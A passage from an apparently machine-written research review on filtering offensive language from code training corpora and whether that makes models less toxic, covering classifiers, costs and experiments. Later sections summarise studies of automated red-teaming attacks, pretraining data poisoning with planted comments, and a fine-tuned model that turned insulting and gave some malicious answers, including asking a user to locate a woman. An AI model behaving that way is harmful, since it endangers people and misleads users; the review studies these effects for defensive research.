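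Estimates of how often programmers offend each other may miss many offensive remarks. *Towards offensive language detection and reduction in four Software Engineering communities* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2021) found offensive language in only 0.07 to 0.43 per cent of over a million comments, depending on the platform. According to Zhuo and colleagues, the labels in that dataset came from Perspective API and search patterns, which are better at finding swearing than condescension. Condescension may be rarer in source files, though, because comments in code are seldom replies to anyone.

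A program can also express a stereotype through its logic. For example, a careers quiz might return "nurse" if the user's sex is female and "doctor" otherwise. The only word in it that a filter might list is "sex", which would also appear in a harmless hospital form. Whether IBM's label covers this program is debatable, since it expresses no hatred and insults nobody directly. But a model could learn the pattern and repeat it in a quiz it writes for someone else. There seems to be no published estimate of how much training code contains such stereotypes.

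### Other languages

An English dictionary will miss most insults in Korean or Portuguese. For *Data hound*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Buzatu (2025) ran language detectors over the comments, strings and identifiers in 3.35 million Java files. About 57 per cent of the files contained only English. Nearly all the others mixed languages, and fewer than 8,000 were entirely in one of the 14 most common languages other than English.

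| Part of the file | English | Most common other language |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 92.4% | Chinese, 3.0% |
| String literals | 92.4% | Chinese, 1.3% |
| Identifiers | 97.8% | Spanish, 0.5% |

The share of files with some non-English text is probably below the 43 per cent that these figures imply, because language detectors make mistakes on short text. Buzatu's detector ranked Galician, a regional language of Spain, third in comments, ahead of Spanish, French and German, which is hard to believe. The percentages in the table should be more reliable, at least for English. They suggest that an English dictionary covers more than 90 per cent of the text in these files.

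That share is falling. Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026), in *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, examined 62,500 repositories in five programming languages. Between 2015 and 2025, non-English comments rose from 3.6 to 11.9 per cent and non-English string literals from 3.2 to 9.6 per cent, while identifiers stayed mostly English. Java had the highest share of non-English comments and strings, so Buzatu's figures may overstate the problem for other programming languages.

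Bhuiyan and colleagues found that Korean grew from 0.3 per cent of messages in GitHub discussions in early 2015 to 5.2 per cent in May 2025, when Chinese made up 3.4 per cent. IBM removed non-English discussions from the GitHub issues it used for Granite, but Mishra and colleagues describe no such step for source files. A Korean insult in a code comment would therefore have stayed in the data unless IBM's dictionary included Korean.

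A developer can add word lists for more languages, but this will also cause more accidental matches like the Swedish "slut", which means "end". Detecting the language of each comment first would avoid some of these, though many comments are too short for their language to be identified.

### How IBM's classifiers score a document

A toxicity classifier scores a whole sentence, so it can detect hostility that no keyword list covers. The classifiers in *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* are versions of BERT that IBM trained further on labelled sentences. BERT is a language model that analyses text instead of writing it. The classifiers score each sentence between 0 and 1. "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003, and replacing "nice" with "bad" raises that to 0.36. "Shamelessly bad" scores 0.61, and replacing "shamelessly" with an expletive raises that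 to 0.98. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags "shamelessly bad", which contains no swearword, but not "very bad".

IBM built classifiers for eleven languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hindi but not Korean or Russian. For some languages, part of the training data came from word lists. IBM labelled a sentence offensive if it contained a listed word and harmless otherwise, so a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat hostile sentences without listed words as harmless. People later checked some high-scoring sentences and removed the false positives, but this did not correct the offensive sentences labelled harmless. The 38-million-parameter classifier that IBM (2024) released publicly covers only English.

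A developer then has to decide from the sentence scores whether to keep the document. The percentage rule mentioned earlier drops a document when enough of its sentences exceed a cut-off. Data Prep Kit instead gives the document the score of its worst sentence and lets the user choose the cut-off.

Take a file whose comments contain 20 sentences, with these invented scores:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
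| 17 ordinary explanations | Below 0.05 |
| "This cache is terrible" | 0.35 |
| "Kill the child process if it hangs" | 0.55 |
| "Whoever wrote this is an idiot" | 0.97 |

Two of the 20 sentences, or 10 per cent, score above a cut-off of 0.5. If the developer drops documents only when more than 20 per cent of their sentences exceed the cut-off, the file stays in the corpus with the insult in it. Under Data Prep Kit's rule, the file scores 0.97 and is removed. Without the insult, Data Prep Kit's rule would still remove the file because of a harmless instruction about a process, while the percentage rule would still keep it.

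Like a word count with a high threshold, the percentage rule therefore misses a lone insult in a long file. The highest-score rule catches the insult, but the longer a harmless file is, the more likely the rule is to remove it. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sentences, independently of one another, a harmless file with n sentences is removed with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18 per cent for 20 sentences and 63 per cent for 100. A higher cut-off would remove fewer harmless files but leave in more mild abuse.

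Data Prep Kit may also miss harmful text in source code because it splits documents into sentences with a tool made for prose. Code has few full stops followed by spaces, so the splitter could treat a long stretch of a program as one sentence. The classifier would then read only the first 512 tokens, the default limit per sentence. Developers should extract the comments before scoring them.

### What the classifiers cost to run

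On an ordinary processor, Data Prep Kit handled 6,160 tokens per second with the 38-million-parameter classifier and 1,140 with a 125-million-parameter one. The table shows what these speeds mean for a corpus of a trillion tokens, assuming processor time costs $0.20 an hour.

| Classifier | Processor-hours | Time on 1,000 processors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 million parameters | 45,000 | 2 days | $9,000 |
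| 125 million parameters | 244,000 | 10 days | $49,000 |

These estimates are rough because Data Prep Kit does not specify the processor and prices vary. Running the job in parallel should not be difficult, since Wood and colleagues designed the toolkit to work on clusters with thousands of processor cores.

Jonker and Gomstyn write that the smaller classifier can run eight times as fast as the larger one on a processor of this kind. Data Prep Kit's figures give a ratio of 5.4, presumably because they include sentence splitting, which takes the same time for both. IBM recommends the larger classifier to anyone who needs better accuracy.

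Scoring only the comments and strings would be much cheaper. If they make up a tenth of the tokens, running the smaller classifier on them would take about 4,500 processor-hours and cost about $900.

### How classifiers fare on programmers' language

IBM warns that its classifier may miss nuanced meanings and make mistakes on text unlike its training data. Comments in source code are unlike most text, and there seems to be no published test of the classifier on them. The closest evidence comes from programmers' messages to one another about code.

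Sarker and colleagues, who found in their 2020 benchmark that detectors often misread technical terms, also measured how much abuse the five detectors missed. The table gives each detector's recall. The researchers could retrain only two of the detectors.

| Detector | General online comments | Code reviews, before retraining | Code reviews, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 99% | 76% | – |
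| STRUDEL, made for software engineers | 99% | 86% | – |
| DPCNN, a neural network | 83% | 29% | 89% |
| BFS, based on BERT | 83% | 25% | 69% |
| HSD, trained on tweets | 43% | 5% | – |

Sarker and colleagues found most of the detectors reliable on expletives, which a word list can find with less computation. STRUDEL had the highest recall on code reviews, but only 35 per cent of the comments it flagged were toxic. Retraining improved the detectors, which suggests that much of the problem was language they had not been trained on.

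Perspective API's 76 per cent is probably too high. To collect enough toxic examples, the researchers took every review comment that Perspective API scored above 0.5 and only 3,320 of the more than 1.3 million with lower scores. The sample therefore contains few of the toxic comments that Perspective API missed. This sampling also explains why 20 per cent of the sampled comments were toxic, when the researchers expected less than 1 per cent in a random sample.

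The same caution applies to the group's later collection of 19,651 review comments, which is 19 per cent toxic because of how the researchers sampled it. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of toxic comments and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others. In this collection, 88 per cent of the comments it flags would be toxic. If only 0.75 per cent of comments were toxic, which is close to the rates reported for GitHub, that share would fall to 18 per cent.

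*ToxiSpanSE* used the larger collection to compare how well a word list and classifiers could mark the words that made a comment toxic. The list of 167 words found 67 per cent of the toxic words with 75 per cent precision, while the best classifier, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, found 93 per cent with 87 per cent precision. More than half of the list came from earlier work on code reviews, so a general list of swearwords might do worse.

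RoBERTa completely missed the toxic words in only 235 sentences, but it wrongly marked words as toxic in 2,226 harmless sentences, about 6.6 per cent of all the harmless ones. At that rate, Data Prep Kit's highest-score rule would remove about three-quarters of harmless files with 20 sentences of comments. The rate should be lower on ordinary comments, because the collection contains unusually many borderline cases.

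More recent classifiers have done better on test data, but not always on other data. Anindya and colleagues trained BERT on 38,761 pull-request comments, and it found 96 per cent of the toxic comments in their test set with 98 per cent precision. Of the 36 toxic comments it missed, 81 per cent were toxic mostly because of their tone, such as sarcasm, passive aggression or mockery. But the researchers had removed comments with explicit profanity from the harmless examples, so the test set contained few harmless comments that a word list or classifier might wrongly flag as toxic.

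Rahman and colleagues trained the same detector with the published code and data and tested it on 5,000 whole GitHub conversations. Its F1 score for toxic conversations fell from 0.97 to 0.148, largely because it flagged isolated expressions of frustration. Their own automated system scored 0.972 on the same conversations, but it had an advantage because they had excluded conversations it marked as doubtful from the sample.

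Large language models have tended to miss toxic text rather than flag harmless text. In the test by Anindya and colleagues, GPT-4o was right about 96 per cent of the comments it flagged but found only 48 per cent of the toxic ones. Rahman and colleagues report that Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, flagged none of 696 harmless conversations but missed 101 of 202 toxic ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones with better instructions may well find more toxic text.

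These percentages should not be applied directly to source files, because a review comment is a message to a colleague, often about their work, while a comment in a file may be three words surrounded by code.

### What a classifier would repair

A classifier with the highest-score rule should catch most lone slurs and open insults, which is its clearest advantage over a word count. It should also catch some hostility in plain words, especially after training on programmers' comments, though it would often miss sarcasm. It is less certain to catch disguised spellings, which Sarker and colleagues describe as a major limitation of toxicity classifiers also.

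Neither a word list nor a sentence classifier would flag the careers quiz, because its offence depends on what the program does with the answer. Both also need separate work for each language. Retraining a classifier on Korean code comments would be difficult because collections of toxic messages between programmers are overwhelmingly in English, as Zhuo and colleagues found.

A word list remains the better tool for identifiers because classifiers learn mostly from sentences and can misread the names in code. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who politely suggested the variable name `is_disgusting_for`, which the paper's system treated as toxic because of the word "disgusting". A filter could sensibly use a word list for identifiers and a classifier for comments and strings.

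The cheapest version would run the classifier only on files with at least one listed word, which made up 1.85 per cent of files in The Stack. Even if these files are long enough to hold 5 per cent of the tokens, the smaller IBM classifier could score them for about $450 per trillion tokens in the corpus, at the price assumed above. Scoring every comment and string would cost about $900 and could also detect insults in files without a listed word, at least in English.

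The classifier's larger drawback is that it removes harmless code. If the average file has ten sentences of comments and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, the highest-score rule removes almost 10 per cent of harmless files. That is about five times the share of The Stack that contains a listed word. Deleting only the flagged comments would keep the code and remove about 1 per cent of harmless comments.

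## Does filtering training text make language models less toxic?

To test whether filters like IBM's reduce offensive output, researchers have trained similar models on filtered and unfiltered data, nearly always using ordinary text instead of code. Filtering reduced toxic output in their experiments, but light filters made little difference and strict ones had side effects. Some of the researchers think developers should keep toxic text in the training data and handle it another way.

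"Toxic" here usually means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The scoring service Perspective API uses this definition. It covers most of what IBM calls HAP.

### How researchers measure toxic output

Most of these experiments use the same benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It contains about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, with equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective API score, each cut in half. Researchers give a model the first half, about 12 tokens on average, and have it generate up to 20 more. Each token is selected partly at random, so they can collect 25 different continuations of every prompt.

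Perspective API gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that a reader would call it toxic. A continuation that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be called toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it is not necessarily more severe. Researchers usually report either the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, or the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

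The second measure can be high even when toxic continuations are rare. If each continuation has probability q of being toxic, at least one of 25 is toxic with probability 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48 per cent of the harmless prompts, which would require a q of only 2.6 per cent if all prompts were alike. The real average is higher because some prompts are much riskier than others. For toxic prompts, the share was 88 per cent. GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 in the test, did no better.

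Researchers can also score output by counting the continuations that contain a word from a list. Anyone can repeat this count years later, whereas Perspective API changes over time, but the count can be misleading. Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on the list used to clean C4. A count using that list would have found almost no toxic output, but the rate of toxic output for harmless prompts, as scored by Perspective API, fell only from 48 to 43 per cent.

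Perspective API was trained on online comments and tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. Its scores correlated with the researchers' judgements at 0.83 for human writing but only 0.65 for GPT-2's. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, a paper on correcting models as they write, took 500 toxic prompts from it to test models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

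### Strict filtering of an already clean corpus

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind paper, compares a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4 with three more trained on versions of C4 filtered by Perspective API score. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The last column covers text generated without a prompt.

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | No prompt |
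|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| C4, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| C4, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| C4, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| C4, with a filter on the output | 100% | 31% | 5% | 1% |

C4 already excluded every page containing a word on its list of banned words, so the experiment measures what a classifier adds to a very strict word filter. Even with its training text filtered this way, the original model wrote toxic text for 44 per cent of harmless prompts.

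The output filter in the last row worked better than any of the training filters, without retraining the language model. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping when one passed a check by a second classifier. A company that runs its own chatbot can use this method, but it offers less protection for downloadable models such as Granite, because users can leave the filter out.

The DeepMind team also asked people to rate 300 continuations from each model, and the human ratings improved along with the automatic scores. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective API scored as very likely to be toxic were harmless according to the raters. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model. The automatic scores may therefore understate how much the strictest filter helped.

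That filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The model performed about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50 to 35 per cent. Its loss, the average prediction penalty, rose by 7 per cent on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34 per cent on those most likely to be. The loss also rose more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. Raters noticed little difference in grammar or clarity.

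*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reports lower maximum toxicity after filtering with a method other than Perspective API, so the basic result does not depend on that tool.

### A word list compared with a classifier

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports the experiment closest to IBM's method. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Their copy of C4 still included the pages that C4's makers had removed for containing bad words, so they could test the word list as well as five Perspective API thresholds.

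They measured toxic output much as DeepMind did. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text in four test sets and to answer questions on a range of subjects. The last two columns show the percentage change from the unfiltered model.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
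| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| One listed word | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8 | Not reported |

Filtering with the word list cut toxic output for harmless prompts by about a quarter, but removed more than a fifth of the data. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed slightly more data and reduced toxic output further, especially for toxic prompts. On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books, papers and code, the word list removed 29 per cent of the data and did about as well as a classifier that removed 19 per cent. A word list therefore reduces toxicity, but less efficiently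 than a classifier.

The lightest filter removed 2.3 per cent of C4, including the documents most likely to be toxic, but had no visible effect on toxic output. This suggests that a filter like IBM's, which allows some bad words in each file and probably removes a similar or smaller share of its corpus, may also have little effect.

The share of text removed is a better basis for comparing studies than the threshold used. DeepMind kept 85 per cent of its documents at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 76 per cent of their data at 0.5. Longpre's team was filtering a less clean copy of C4 and may have measured its size differently.

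Models trained on filtered text were also worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to a programmer who wants help with a chat filter. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic 8 per cent of C4, recognition improved by 1.4 per cent and question answering by 1.7 per cent, but toxic output rose by 16 per cent. They conclude that developers should prioritise recognising toxicity and use later methods to prevent toxic output. That makes sense for a finished chatbot but doesn't help users of a base model.

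Other kinds of cleaning can work against a toxicity filter. Keeping only text that resembled Wikipedia or books made the models better at most tasks but raised toxic output by 7 to 11 per cent. Books are well edited but contain plenty of swearing and sex. Removing code and mathematics, which made up 19 per cent of the Pile, changed toxic output by less than 1 per cent. This suggests that programmers' comments contribute very little to the ordinary prose a general model writes, though the prompts did not ask for code.

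Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. They also point out that their question-answering results might reflect the smaller amount of training text rather than its content.

### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

A model could instead learn from toxic text while also learning that it is undesirable. Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared this approach with filtering in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They trained it on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, after scoring every sentence with the toxicity classifier Detoxify.

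For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents with an average score above 0.00078, a very low threshold, and repeated the remaining ones until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. For the labelled model, they kept every document but placed a "good" tag before each sentence that scored below a threshold and a "bad" tag before the others, so the model learned to predict a sentence given its tag. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" tag and blocked the "bad" one.

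The average toxicity score of 4,096 unprompted samples was 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way and 92 per cent lower, at 0.0011, for the labelled model. The filtered model had the second-lowest score. The labelled model also matched the ordinary model at guessing the last word of a passage, while the filtered model did worse. On a separate task, avoiding style errors in Python, filtering worked better than labelling.

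Korbak and colleagues then used another language model to write prompts that might provoke offensive replies, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The labelled and filtered models both resisted the prompts much better than the ordinary one, but all grew more toxic with each round.

The labels reduced toxicity most when the model saw them from the start of training, rather than only for the last half or the last tenth. This fits an earlier result from Gehman and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 a small amount of extra training with labels and reduced its toxic output for harmless prompts only from 48 to 44 per cent.

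Labelling would help with code corpora by keeping the moderation software that a keyword filter deletes. But it also lets anyone who downloads the model easily request abuse, by starting a prompt with the "bad" tag. The experiment used a very small model, so the 92 per cent figure may not hold for a large one.

### The case for keeping toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that developers should sometimes add toxic text to the training data. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model has more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They reason that if the training data contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may lie close to those for unrelated concepts, and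 pushing the model away from toxicity will damage those concepts as well.

They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other, max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, where each v is a unit vector representing a concept. With N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept must have an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). They first trained a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. As they added examples of the rarest concepts, those concepts' entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

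They then trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. 4chan's share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text but were also better at recognising it, and simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the models' internal activations.

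The next step was to correct the models. One method, steering, shifts some of a model's internal numbers away from a direction associated with toxicity during text generation. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity on the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both measures.

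| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 (2.60) | 46.1 (2.62) |
| Polite instruction in the prompt | 31.0 (2.62) | 24.8 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 24.8 (2.63) | 20.1 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 20.4 (2.72) | 14.3 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 13.3 (2.88) | 7.1 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 28.0 (2.68) | 25.8 (2.71) |
| DPO | 29.7 (2.71) | 13.0 (2.73) |

With every correction method, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model. The DPO result is the strongest, because the 4chan model's toxicity was less than half the clean model's at almost the same loss. The steering results are weaker than they look, because strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave similar toxicity (13.3 and 14.3) at a similar loss (2.88 and 2.85). Ordinary instruction tuning, which most developers already do, produced only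 a small difference.

Li and colleagues also tested the models against automatically generated attacks. With strong steering, 38.5 per cent of attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46 per cent on the clean one. They tested 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

The paper calls its answer to the filtering question definitive, which is too strong for a study of one small model and one unusually abusive forum. The best results came with around 10 per cent 4chan text, far more toxic material than a code corpus contains. Before correction, the 4chan model was also about 50 per cent more toxic than the clean one, and people would get that uncorrected version if a developer released the base model.

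### Removing, rewriting and explaining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that filtering alone can backfire, but they did not conclude that models should be trained on raw abuse. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of it. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned them on school mathematics, a kind of harmless training that often weakens a model's refusals.

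The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, while a model trained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8 per cent. Maini and colleagues think the second model had seen too little unsafe material to learn how to respond. When they added back the moderately unsafe text, rewritten to explain the dangers or the history, the rate fell to 33.6 per cent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and adding lessons on why the requests were wrong lowered it to 20.0 per cent. Tagging unsafe passages and using a method to steer the model away from them as it wrote reduced the rate to about 8 per cent.

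This experiment measured whether a model would help with things like fraud or hacking, not whether it swore or insulted people, and a model that refuses such requests can still be abusive. The results support Li and colleagues' point that a model may need some knowledge of bad material to avoid it. The two studies reach different conclusions about what form that knowledge should take, and nobody seems to have compared raw and rewritten abuse in the same experiment.

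Research from 2026 has not settled this question. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that training without any filter can produce the best language models, but it concerns data quality in general. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and that developers could still train the filtered models to behave well on medical questions. This is evidence against the idea that a model must know a subject well before developers can correct its behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial documents to the training data improved models' later behaviour, apparently without any need to filter the rest.

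The models these researchers trained to test the effects of filtering out or adding toxic text all had fewer than two billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger and go through much more correction after pretraining, which could make filtering the pretraining text matter less.

### Training a model to swear

Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, one researcher investigated whether teaching a model to use profanity, which many people dislike but which need not hurt anyone, would similarly change its other behavior.

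The researcher asked Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, to explain random Wikipedia topics, then had another model rewrite the answers with plenty of swearing but the same facts. About 2,000 rewritten answers passed a check by two models for hostile or misleading content. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the polite originals, then asked both copies the open-ended questions from the earlier experiments, such as what they would wish for.

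The first copy swore a great deal. It was also less coherent, sometimes insulted the user, and gave more selfish or provocative answers. When asked how it would rule the world, it often proposed radical left-wing policies, such as a global minimum wage or a ban on most fossil fuels. In one answer, it asked the user to find out where a particular woman lived.

A language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they agreed with human values, and it clearly marked down answers that contained swearing. The researcher switched to a different grader and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the penalty but did not remove it. One crude, insulting reply to a bored user scored 0 even though it offered to help. The researcher then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and judged only 10 clearly malicious and two merely selfish. The copy trained on polite answers gave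 no malicious ones.

The grader greatly overestimated the harm, but some of it may have been real. The researcher thought the answers sounded like those of a person who swears a lot, which would explain why they contained rudeness and strong opinions as well as swearing. This was an informal test of one model, and the researcher did most of the judging, with relatives checking ten of the decisions.

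Fine-tuning on the 2,000 answers provides little evidence about the effect of rare swearing in pretraining data. Every answer contained profanity and followed a polite, ordinary question. A model that gives each swearword a probability of one in 18,000, roughly the rate of offensive words in The Stack, incurs a penalty of −log(1/18,000), or 9.8, every time one appears. The quickest way to reduce that penalty is to swear in every answer. In pretraining, more than 98 per cent of source files contain no listed word, so swearing everywhere would raise the total penalty. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training corrects the swearing.

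Rare text can influence a base model if it repeats the same message. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this by planting comments that favoured one of two named things over the other. When these comments made up 0.01 per cent of the training tokens, a small model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured one 64.8 per cent of the time, up from 55.3 per cent. In the larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent of the effect remained after instruction tuning. Scattered swearing about bugs has no common message, and later training would probably weaken its influence too.

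### The size of the effect and its price

The two largest sets of filtering results agree fairly well despite their differences. Developers had to remove about 40 per cent of the text to halve the rate of toxic output for harmless prompts. Longpre and colleagues removed 39 per cent of C4 and cut the rate by 53 per cent, and DeepMind removed 43 per cent of its documents and cut it by 55 per cent. Filtering with C4's word list removed 21 per cent of C4 and 29 per cent of the Pile, and cut the rate by 24 per cent on both. Filters that removed between 1 and 3 per cent of the data changed the rate by at most 6 per cent.

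A light filter might work better on code than on web text. If most of the swearing in a code corpus is in a small number of files, deleting those files removes a larger share of the bad words than of the code. But many of the files with the highest counts are word lists and tests for moderation software, and deleting them would do little to stop a model from writing an insult in a comment.

Light filtering only slightly lowers scores on general tests. Removing up to a quarter of C4 lowered question-answering scores by 2 per cent or less, and much of that may be due to having less text. The ability to recognise abuse declined at every threshold, and in DeepMind's experiment the models got worse mainly at predicting toxic text and text by or about minorities. A company that controls how people use its model can filter the output instead, which reduced toxicity more than even the strictest training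 filter and left the training data intact.

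## Has filtering been shown to change what code models write?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing what the same code model writes when trained with and without a filter for hateful, abusive and profane content. Mishra and colleagues do not report testing Granite for offensive output.

*The Stack* (2022), which introduced the collection of source files of that name, warned that comments may contain offensive language that models could learn. Few researchers have followed this up. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) found only limited work on how toxicity filters affect models of any kind. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026), which summarizes earlier reviews, found that eight of them discussed toxicity, fewer than discussed accuracy or robustness. The problems it lists under toxicity are mostly security flaws,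 leaked private data and poorly chosen names, so even that count overstates the attention paid to abuse.

### The closest experiment on code

One experiment removed faulty code, rather than offensive code, from a training set and measured the result. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, collected 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each with a description. They checked the functions with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns such as security holes. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all the functions, and another copy on the set without the functions that Semgrep flagged or that had syntax errors. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

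| Problem | Share of the full training set | Output after full training | Output after cleaned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality flaw | 4.98% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Syntax error | 0.8% | 7.13% | 6.68% |

Cleaning removed about 6 per cent of the training functions and reduced flawed output by 63 per cent, while the two copies of the model wrote correct code about equally often. Syntax errors hardly fell, even though Semgrep found none in the cleaned training set. This is probably because the model picks up insecure habits from programmers' code but produces most syntax errors on its own. Swearing is more like an insecure habit, since a model is unlikely to swear in a comment unless its training data includes programmers' swearing.

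This effect is much larger than that of light filtering on web text, where removing about 2 per cent of the data made no visible difference. This is probably because Improta and colleagues removed every flaw their tool could find and then judged the output with the same tool. IBM's filter, by contrast, keeps every file below its threshold. In the invented corpus used earlier to compare thresholds, a limit of five hits kept 86 per cent of the files that contained hateful, abusive or profane text.

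The experiment also started from a model already pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which may explain why some flaws remained after the cleaning. Improta and colleagues deleted inline comments from all the training functions, so their models could not have learned from rude ones.

### What early code models wrote

Without a direct test, the remaining evidence comes from developers who measured the offensive output of a finished model. OpenAI did this for Codex, which it made by training its general language model GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) considered whether Codex might write less prejudiced comments than GPT-3, because programmers' comments are more neutral than most text on the internet, or might instead fall back on what GPT-3 had already learned.

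OpenAI prompted Codex and GPT-3 to write about different genders, races and religions, and counted which words appeared nearby. Codex's comments had similar biases to GPT-3's text, though with less variety. Both models used "terrorist" and "violent" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions.

OpenAI then ran the same count on the comments in its GitHub training files. Negative and profane words were no more common near words for race, gender or religion than elsewhere. Codex had therefore probably learned these associations from GPT-3's original training text, which a filter on GitHub comments would not have changed. The same problem could affect any code model built on a general one.

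Counting nearby words is crude because it ignores what a sentence means, and OpenAI used prompts that called for text about these groups. OpenAI tentatively concluded that Codex would do less harm than GPT-3 in typical use, because programmers tend to give it precise, neutral prompts, but about as much harm in the worst cases.

*CodeGen* (2022) presents a model first trained on the Pile, which contains some profanity. Its developers saw no profanity in their samples but warned that the model might still produce it. The warning was sensible because seeing no profanity is weak evidence unless the number of samples is large. If a model produces profanity with probability p in each sample, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, 300 samples would all be clean about 5 per cent of the time.

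Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed figures in *StarCoder*. They gave three models 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark of half-finished web sentences used in most text-model experiments, and generated one response of up to 128 tokens to each. A classifier flagged responses it scored at 0.5 or higher for toxicity. They also counted responses containing a word from the list used to clean C4.

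| Model | Flagged by classifier | Contained a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, a general model | 0.74% | 1.43% |
| StarCoderBase | 0.42% | 1.12% |
| CodeGen-Multi-16B | 0.21% | 0.82% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher rates for text models in the filtering experiments, which counted a prompt as producing toxic output if any of 25 responses was toxic.

The difference between StarCoderBase and LLaMA on the word list is statistically borderline. Assuming each model gave 10,000 independent responses, 112 of StarCoderBase's and 143 of LLaMA's contained a listed word. The test statistic is z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average and n is the number of responses per model. Here z is 1.95, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for significance. The difference is clearer on the classifier, where z is about 3.

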